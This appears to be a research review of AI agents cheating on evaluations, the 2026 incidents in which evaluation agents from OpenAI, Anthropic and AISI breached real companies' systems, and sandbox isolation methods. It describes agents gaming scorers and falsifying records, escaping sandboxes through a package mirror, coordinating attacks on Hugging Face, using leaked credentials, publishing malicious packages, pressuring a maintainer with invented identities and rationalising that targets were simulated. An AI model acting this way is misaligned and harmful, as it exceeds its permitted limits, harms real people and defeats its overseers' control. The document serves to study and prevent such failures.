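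Neither study isolates rewards for cheating as the cause. The DeepSeek models that Thaman compared differ in all their training after the base model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some earlier models weren't capable enough to cheat on the more complicated tasks. They also couldn't tell whether the later models had cheated in training or had learned a style of reasoning that leads to cheating. Gui argues that models learn to look for answers because their training environments leaked them, but the study didn't examine any training.

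### Access and feedback

How often agents cheat also depends on what they can access. Thaman reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting access to files, protecting the scorer and checking each step, and the agents still solved almost as many tasks as before. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but also made agents worse at the original tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests avoided most of that loss, though they could still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

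Feedback has a smaller effect. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. The same feedback raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

The scaffold had a less consistent effect. In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks with a scaffold that offered more tools. Prasad and colleagues found no significant difference in cheating when they moved two models from the developers' own scaffolds to a shared one; one model cheated slightly more and the other slightly less.

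### What prompts can change

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how well it works. Zhong and colleagues compared loose instructions with strict ones that told agents to stop and explain any faulty test. They also tested a command that let agents end the run and ask for human help.

| Change, on tasks with contradictory tests | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
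|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions on LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions on LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions on SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions on SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop on SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop on SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Strict wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but reduced it much less on SWE-bench, where an agent has to work through a whole codebase. The option to stop worked far better there for OpenAI's models but made much less difference for Opus 4.1.

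Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the same split when they gave models a way out of impossible tasks. OpenAI's and xAI's models gamed the tasks much less, while other developers' models gamed them about as much as before or slightly more. They also tried forbidding the specific shortcut in each setting, which reduced gaming in every model except Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They warn that this would probably work less well in practice, because developers would rarely know every shortcut in advance.

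Warning agents against a specific shortcut doesn't always reduce cheating much, either. In half of the BAITBENCH runs, Prasad and colleagues told agents not to use overlapping or duplicated data, a warning that covered the shortcuts in two of the three tasks. The cheating rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, with a drop of 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the warning. One possible reason for the small overall effect is that the agents still had to maximise the public score, and the shortcut was the easiest way to do so.

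The largest reported reduction comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from its products, instead of the generic prompt it uses for testing research models. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the task.)

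OpenAI ran an experiment rather than reviewing old records, but it didn't report the rate before the change or the number of runs. It also identified the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so their separate effects are unknown. The experiment covered attacks on infrastructure, and an agent that stops those might still copy an answer or change a test.

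Prompts can also fail by leaving a rule out. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses the July cybersecurity challenge in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI had listed the networks the agents could attack and given them open internet access so they could download tools, but it hadn't told them what else they could or couldn't do online. AISI names this omission as a possible cause.

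## What happened when evaluations reached real systems in 2026?

In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had used a misconfigured container service to get the answer to a hacking challenge after the challenge's target failed to start. The model stayed on OpenAI's own test machines. In 2026, agents working on the same kind of challenge broke into companies' live systems, published malicious software and tried to deceive real people. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed most of these cases between 21 July and 4 August.

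### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began in training. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents, but its sandbox had no internet access. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory, the shared package service that agents' traffic would bring down in July. The attempt failed but left a stray file behind. Four days later, another agent couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. By 13 May, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing software.

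By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated job with filtered web access found six leaked access keys for Hugging Face and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Around this time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet use. OpenAI now accepts that these and other early signs could have led to a faster response. In late June, agents took administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI replaced it after the July outage, which erased the messages.

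OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents regained internet access on 8 July through another unknown flaw in Artifactory. That night, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the service to ask other agents for ideas. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

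On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers. OpenAI counts 41 affected production servers. Less than 13 hours after taking control of one of them, the agents had administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

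The attack slowed partly by accident when many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents hadn't been discussing a point at which many of them would run out of budget. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity because agents in later runs had taken control of parts of the company's own research systems. On 20 July, responders investigating the activity found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its response, so the two companies were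 probably looking at the same attack. The attack had ended a week before OpenAI learned of its agents' part in it. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym on 20 July, made the incident public on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

### A check that didn't exist

OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, concluded more specifically that the agents' main motive was to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

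In ExploitGym, an agent must capture a flag by exploiting one specified vulnerability in a target program. The instructions warned agents that they would fail if they took any other route. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without attacking the target.

The agents didn't think submitting the flags they already had would be enough. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them broke into another company, largely to get past the check they expected. OpenAI used no such check, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had.

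Before the attack, the board's main projects were to replace the targets with easier versions, falsify the agents' records and tamper with the scoring. Agents built easier versions of many targets. OpenAI confirms that they also got a substitute stored under a trusted name, but it found no evidence that any evaluation ran the substitute. To tamper with the scoring, they learned the beginning of the command that started the scorer. They got further with falsifying records, but only in small tests.

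One agent organised much of this work. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, and it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some of the agents it directed gave up their own chance of passing. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could crash their sandbox or destroy their target, so that others could learn from the result. When volunteers hesitated, other agents pressed them to keep their promises. Even if nobody outside had come to harm, these runs could not have produced useful scores, because a benchmark score is supposed to describe a model working alone on its own task, and many of these agents were neither working alone nor trying to solve their own task.

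The interest in Hugging Face grew out of the same projects. Agents hoped its private data included records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer judged them. The organiser also hoped Hugging Face's machines might supply the targets, but agents looked for a connection between the two and found none.

Wijk and colleagues measured motives by having a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. These last two figures are uncertain because a record of another run could serve both purposes, and the researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail. The wide interest in the scorer is better supported,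 since the messages on the board also suggest it. It is also consistent with OpenAI's account, because most of these agents were interested in solutions too.

The agents generally knew they were out of bounds. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90% joined in. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another took part in the hacking but vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

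### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the early message boards in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They did not examine how the behaviour arose, how good OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment for the assessment, but OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000.

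The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed a lie. They couldn't query the research model.

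The researchers' evidence is strongest on the scale of the activity. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them, and the results suggested that agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity in the days they studied. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the researchers estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Their descriptions of what agents believed and wanted depend far more on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation. All the data came from OpenAI. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs, so they didn't check its claims.

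### Open paths at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which agents might have reached the internet. The review found three incidents involving six runs, all in environments built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. According to their prompts, the agents had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

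In four runs, the fictional company that Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. The agent couldn't reach the fictional target, so it broke into the real company, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later summary, the agent also deleted records.

In the second incident, Mythos 5 tried to get the fictional company to install a malicious package by publishing it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the agent used to get into that company's live database.

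In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, including a case the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in this January run, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for a model to read. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

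Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is weak evidence of how an agent behaves once it is online, because Anthropic selected runs in which internet access was possible and doesn't report how many agents reached the internet.

Irregular told OpenAI of a similar case on 29 July. An OpenAI model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model broke into the real website and then used credentials it found there. The name match is so similar to the one in the Opus 4.7 case that both may have come from the same exercise, but neither company says so. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, but OpenAI doesn't name those developers.

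Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular on 30 July as saying that its own investigation was ongoing, so the public details of these cases come mainly from the models' developers.

### Permitted access at AISI

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. In its July challenge, seven models made 122 runs on two simulated networks, and AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the other five models' 44 runs.

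Most of the 19 events came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project, so the count makes them look more numerous than they were. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

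GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were milder. It reused a login token that another agent had left online. It also opened a server in its own sandbox to the internet to try to reach the simulated network, but the server setup didn't work.

Some prompts contained a mistake that led agents to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain their behavior, because agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, or close to four million messages, for older cases.

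### How the causes differ

| Incident | How agents reached outside systems | What the instructions covered | Who found it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | They broke through the boundary | Use only the specified vulnerability | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | A path left open by mistake | No internet access, but no limit on where to look for the flag | Anthropic, in a later review |
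| OpenAI's model at Irregular | A path left open by mistake | No internet access | Irregular |
| AISI | Access granted on purpose | Which networks to attack, but not how to use the internet | AISI's security monitoring |

The mistake at Irregular was the easiest to prevent. Trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox would have revealed it, and Anthropic lists such checks among the precautions that both companies should have taken. OpenAI had tried to close off the internet, but its agents found flaws in Artifactory that the software's developer didn't know about, so a routine test might have missed them. Only further barriers or stopping the runs earlier would have helped. AISI had deliberately allowed open access because it judged this worth the risk and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

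The incidents also differ in how much the agents could have misunderstood. Anthropic's agents had a false statement in their prompt and no list of permitted targets. AISI's agents had a list of targets but no rules for using the internet. OpenAI's agents had a clear rule and discussed at length how to get around it. They often acknowledged that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task, so the attack on it is the hardest of these cases to explain as confusion. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, but stresses that it arose from an unusual combination of circumstances.

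### Operational failure or alignment failure?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An aligned model reliably acts as its developers intend, which includes respecting the limits they set. Anthropic's agents had been told to attack a target and that they were offline. Security exercises contain a lot of realistic detail, so a convincing website didn't prove that the target was real. None of the agents pursued a goal of its own, and the newest of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real.

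By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regrets drawing strong conclusions in July from its models' chains of thought about what they believed.

The Mythos 5 run caused the most concern. Early on, the agent wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026, and never seriously reconsidered. It even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which was unlikely to be part of an exercise.

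Anthropic tested this reasoning by showing the evidence to fresh copies of the model, and by restarting the run from various points with something changed:

| What Anthropic did | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Showed it each tool output on its own | Judged 79% of them to come from real systems, compared with about 1% during the run |
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before the agent committed to its plan | Said the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went out of bounds just as often |
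| Stated outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated one |
| Reminded it which systems were in scope, immediately before its next action | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |

The first two results are strong evidence that the model didn't make an innocent mistake. It could recognise a real system when it saw the evidence without the rest of the run, and becoming less sure that it was in a simulation didn't make it more careful. The next two results support Anthropic's original view, since a plain statement of the facts or the rules was usually enough to stop the model. A better prompt might well have prevented the incident. But the last result shows that the effect of a reminder faded quickly, and agents in these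 evaluations worked for 10 to 34 hours.

These experiments are limited because each restarted run inherited what the agent had already done, which may have pushed it to continue, and because language models graded most of the answers. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was dishonest, and attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak hints that the model believed something other than what it wrote.

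The September tests also changed how the other two models look. Anthropic had been optimistic partly because the internal research model decided to stop. When Anthropic reran that part of the transcript, the model kept attacking in most attempts, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 looks somewhat better. It knew its target was a real company but assumed the company had been included in the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this.

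Criticism from outside Anthropic has come mainly from AISI and concerns AISI's own incident, not the ones at Irregular. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July challenge as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

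The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that it thinks it is in a simulation. This directly challenges the reasoning in Anthropic's July post. However, the people in a recreated challenge really are simulated, so a model can reach the right conclusion for bad reasons. Asking a model whether an attack would hurt anyone may also introduce a thought that wasn't in its context when it decided to attack.

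The original AISI runs help to separate the two explanations, because all seven models had the same kind of open access. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and the other six models in about 1% of theirs. If open access had been the only cause, the rates should have been closer. The runs weren't fully independent, which weakens the comparison, but the gap is still difficult to explain without some difference between the models.

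Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, and it is probably right. AISI takes a similar position about its own tests, writing that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026). The operational failures explain how agents were able to do damage, but not why Mythos 5 acted as it did. On that question, Anthropic's later assessment, which is less comfortable for the company as the models' developer, is more convincing than its first. The later assessment rests on experiments, while the July post largely accepted the models' own account of their beliefs.

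### Newer models and outside reviews

When Anthropic rebuilt the challenge from the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused the drop, and found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the results don't show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

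Anthropic and AISI examined the AISI incident separately and both published on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs in which agents went out of bounds. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and the models' awareness of being tested.

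METR could provide a more independent view. By September it had agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. AISI said in August that it planned to have METR review its incident too. METR doesn't appear to have published findings from either investigation.

It has published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses what Anthropic wrote in August about the risk of misaligned models. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's report, so it can't settle what happened in the runs. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi,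 2026) reports that METR researchers have since received much wider access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews.

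## Which kinds of isolation hold, and what do they cost?

Every agent in the 2026 incidents was running in a sandbox. At Irregular and AISI, the sandbox had an internet connection, so how well it isolated the agent from the host machine hardly mattered. At OpenAI, the agents broke out of it. An evaluator has to decide how strongly to isolate the agent's code from the host machine and what the code may contact.

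### From a shared kernel to a separate network

A program in an ordinary container gets memory, files and other resources by making requests, called system calls, to the host's kernel. Linux offers about 340 kinds of system call, and a typical filter still lets a container use about 300, according to shayon's blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*. Each permitted call runs directly in the host's kernel, so a flaw in any of them could give an agent control of the host and every other sandbox on it. In the newsletter post *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, manveerc considers containers good enough for code a company's own staff wrote, but not for any code a language model generates.

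gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It answers most system calls itself and makes far fewer calls to the host's kernel. An agent would usually have to break gVisor first and then the host. The drawback is that programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and programs that need unusual kernel features may not run at all. Common agent software does run. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, put three agent programs in separate gVisor sandboxes, along with the models behind them and a chat server. That doesn't guarantee that every benchmark task will work, and gVisor didn't stop all the resource-exhaustion attacks that Yang and colleagues tried.

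Firecracker and Kata Containers use small virtual machines, each with its own stripped-down kernel and few simulated devices. Docker chose this design for coding agents, as its *Isolation layers* explains. An agent that compromises the kernel in such a machine can reach the host or other sandboxes only if it can also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor. One vendor's guide, *sandbox runtime*, leaves out this condition when it states that a compromised kernel "cannot affect other sandboxes or the host". The guide argues more convincingly that a hypervisor exposes much less to an attacker than the Linux kernel does.

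The extra startup time is trivial for most evaluations. *Agent Sandboxing* gives startup times of under 100 milliseconds for a container and 100 to 500 milliseconds for a small virtual machine. Even an extra half second per start adds less than ten minutes of machine time over 1,000 runs, and a single run can last hours. The extra memory matters more. If each virtual machine needed another 0.25 GB for its own kernel, the 56 GB that held 14 sandboxes of 4 GB in the earlier example would hold 13.

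A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system, so it can imitate an office computer or a server that a container can't. It starts more slowly and takes up more disk space and memory. It also simulates more devices, and a flaw in the code for any of them could let an agent escape.

The most complete separation is a network with no connection to any other, so the evaluator has to bring in all the software beforehand. AISI's documentation for Inspect describes an option for such machines that checks that every container image is present before any run starts. Some installations of Inspect also download parts of their own tools at first use, so the evaluator has to fetch these in advance too.

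Outside evaluators can rarely go this far, because the strongest models run on their developers' servers and the harness has to reach them. But the harness can stay connected while the sandbox is cut off. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how Hawk, its evaluation platform, does this. In one of Hawk's strictest settings, the sandbox is a virtual machine with no network card. Code inside it has no network to attack, though the sandbox still shares a physical machine with other software.

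| Isolation | What it shares with the host | What a failure exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Kernel and hardware | The host and all its sandboxes | Little |
| Container with gVisor | Hardware, and the host's kernel behind gVisor's own | The same, but usually only after two failures | Slower system calls, and some software fails |
| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | The host, if the hypervisor fails | Memory for an extra kernel |
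| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware, with more simulated devices | The host, if the hypervisor fails | More memory and disk, slower starts |
| Separate network | Nothing | The machines on that network | Its own hardware, and no live services |

### Breaking out of containers on request

AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to test how well containers hold AI agents. Its 18 scenarios cover three layers of container software: four concern the system that manages containers across machines, eight concern the container's settings and the software that starts it, and six concern the kernel. The designers planted a publicly known weakness in each scenario and told the agent to escape, but not which weakness to look for. The agent succeeded if it read a flag stored in the virtual machine around the container.

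In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave each model five attempts at each scenario, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49% (the paper also gives 56%). The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18%, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%.

Whether a model escaped depended mostly on the kind of weakness. Large models usually escaped when the weakness was a common configuration mistake, such as giving a container privileges it didn't need. A security professional would need less than half an hour to exploit one of these mistakes. At the third of five difficulty levels, where escaping required knowledge of a particular flaw or several steps, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time. No model escaped at the top two levels. AISI's *Can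 AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

Agents escaped more often with larger token budgets, and each time the budget grew by the same factor, the success rate rose by roughly the same amount. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an agent that failed could cheaply try again. When the researchers told the models what the weakness was, both leading models escaped much sooner on small budgets, which suggests that finding the flaw was harder at first than exploiting it. With more tokens, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard scenarios but hardly changed GPT-5's.

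GPT-5.2 escaped 27% of the time, far less than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training made it worse at long tasks. But GPT-5.2 also refused four of the 18 scenarios in its first reply, and in 92% of its failures it stopped working before it had used up its tokens. So it may have escaped less often partly because it was unwilling to try. That would not reassure an evaluator much, because a model that refuses to break out when asked might still do it when it is stuck on something else.

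The finding that the hardest scenarios defeated every model lasted about two months. Marchand and colleagues added newer models with budgets of 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. The success rates in this table assume the usual 90 attempts per model:

| Model | Success rate | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
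|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 67% | 30 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 32 | 15 |

These models had 40 times the original budget, so the improvement isn't all due to the models. But the crashes may make them look weaker than they are. An agent would try a risky attack, break its own sandbox and lose the ability to run anything else, typically about a tenth of the way through the record. All of Mythos Preview's failures involved such a crash. In some runs, the agent crashed the surrounding virtual machine as well as the container.

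The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the attack. That depends on someone investigating the crash, as OpenAI's staff did after the Artifactory outage.

Every scenario had a security hole in it, the agent knew that it was supposed to escape, and nobody was monitoring for attacks, so these percentages don't measure the chance that an agent will escape from a well-maintained container. The researchers also excluded attacks on the hypervisor, so the benchmark can't show how well virtual machines hold. It does show that a container's security depends on its settings and updates, which are both easy to get wrong. While the researchers were building the benchmark, models found four ways out that nobody had planned, some of which used default login details left in the virtual machine.

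### Tools, host and network

AISI's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit, released in August 2025, separates three kinds of isolation that evaluators often treat as one. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the code from taking over the machine it runs on. Network isolation controls which other systems the code can contact.

An evaluation can be strong on one kind of isolation and weak on another. AISI's challenge in July 2026 ran in virtual machines with open internet access, so it had good host isolation but almost no network isolation. A model that can only search the web can't run code to escape, but it can still find leaked answers.

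The toolkit adds support for Docker containers on one machine, larger groups of containers with Kubernetes, and virtual machines with Proxmox. AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in models) adopt it. At the time, AISI was mainly concerned that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure.

When a task's author doesn't write a Docker configuration, Inspect generates one with no network access. If the author supplies a configuration, it replaces Inspect's entirely, and Docker allows outgoing internet traffic by default. An author who adds a file just to cap a container's memory could therefore connect the agent to the internet without noticing. Inspect blocks some unsafe shared folders, but AISI warns that these checks don't cover other settings that give an agent access to the host, or missing security updates. Models exploited these kinds of weakness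 most easily in SandboxEscapeBench.

Hawk blocks outside connections by default. At its standard level, the task's own settings determine what the sandbox can reach. At the strict level, the person running the evaluation decides, and Hawk rejects any task that requests internet access this person hasn't granted. Strict sandboxes also run under gVisor or in virtual machines. Standard sandboxes are usually ordinary containers. METR's *hardening high risk evals* recommends them only for tasks that can't run at the strict level.

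METR documents what the strict settings stop tasks from doing. Many hacking tasks begin with a port scan, which checks what network services a computer offers. One strict setting routes all traffic through a proxy (a program that passes requests on), which makes every port look open, so the scan is useless. Pings also fail under this setting. A virtual machine with no network card gets no time signal, so its clock can drift, which matters if the task involves timing. Tasks that need a graphics processor can't use some of these settings.

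An evaluator with such a task can rewrite it or move it to a looser setting. The choice affects both the safety of the run and the score, because failing after a port scan that returned meaningless results doesn't show that an agent can't hack.

### The services a sandbox can reach

The attack on Hugging Face shows why strong isolation isn't enough. OpenAI reports that on 9 July, two agents separately gained full administrator rights on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through Artifactory.

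Artifactory served as a package mirror, which supplies copies of public software so that sandboxes don't have to contact public sites directly. But a mirror needs internet access to fetch new packages and has to accept requests from the sandboxes, so a flaw in it can connect the sandboxes to the internet.

Some of OpenAI's workloads could also read web pages through a cache that applied central rules about which content they could access. In May, while the cache was still in place, agents reached sites it was not meant to allow by relaying requests through a permitted website.

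The mirror was weaker because many workloads shared one login. OpenAI had no separate account to shut off when a particular agent misbehaved, and in June agents used this ordinary login to gain administrator access. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. These changes addressed the known attacks, but agents could still reach a complicated service, and they soon found another flaw.

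A leaked key can give agents access to other people's machines. On 9 July, agents shared a key to a cybersecurity workload belonging to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out cloud sandboxes, and gained administrator control inside the workload's container. Containing OpenAI's experiment then depended partly on the customer's isolation, which OpenAI had no say in setting up.

METR tries to limit these connections with a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. For ordinary permitted sites, the proxy lets agents read but not upload. An agent can copy a project from GitHub, for example, but can't send changes back. METR acknowledges that an agent can still put information in the address of a page it requests. Hawk also prevents sandboxes from contacting one another directly, but two agents with access to the same outside site might still communicate there.

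Hawk keeps the keys for the model out of the sandbox as well. The harness holds the evaluator's temporary login and makes all the requests to the model. This protects the login, but the harness must then have network access and read whatever the sandbox sends back. AISI has warned that agents may one day attack Inspect's code this way, and says it is considering defences.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed

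OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run in virtual machines. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and an independent set protects the wider cluster. The second set matters more because agents had already taken control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes in July. The company is also replacing or restricting shared services. High-risk workloads may reach internet content only through a cache, so their isolation will depend heavily on how well OpenAI has secured it.

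Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and has unreleased models attack the virtualisation software to find weaknesses. As part of a security effort that started in April, before the July disclosures, it had also begun blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but this did not protect sandboxes at Irregular.

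AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations after its incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, it had tightened internet access controls and reconsidered how it designs evaluations and their environments. All three organisations have also added monitoring meant to catch dangerous runs in progress.

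There is little evidence so far that the new isolation works. Anthropic searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke its sandbox's boundary to reach an outside system. Models had exploited various misconfigurations, but without compromising anything outside. This is encouraging, but those runs took place before the new isolation, so they don't test it. OpenAI said its initial security assessments were under way and its continuous testing with AI attackers was still in development. OpenAI's July repair also looked complete until agents tried it, which is a reason to wait for the results.

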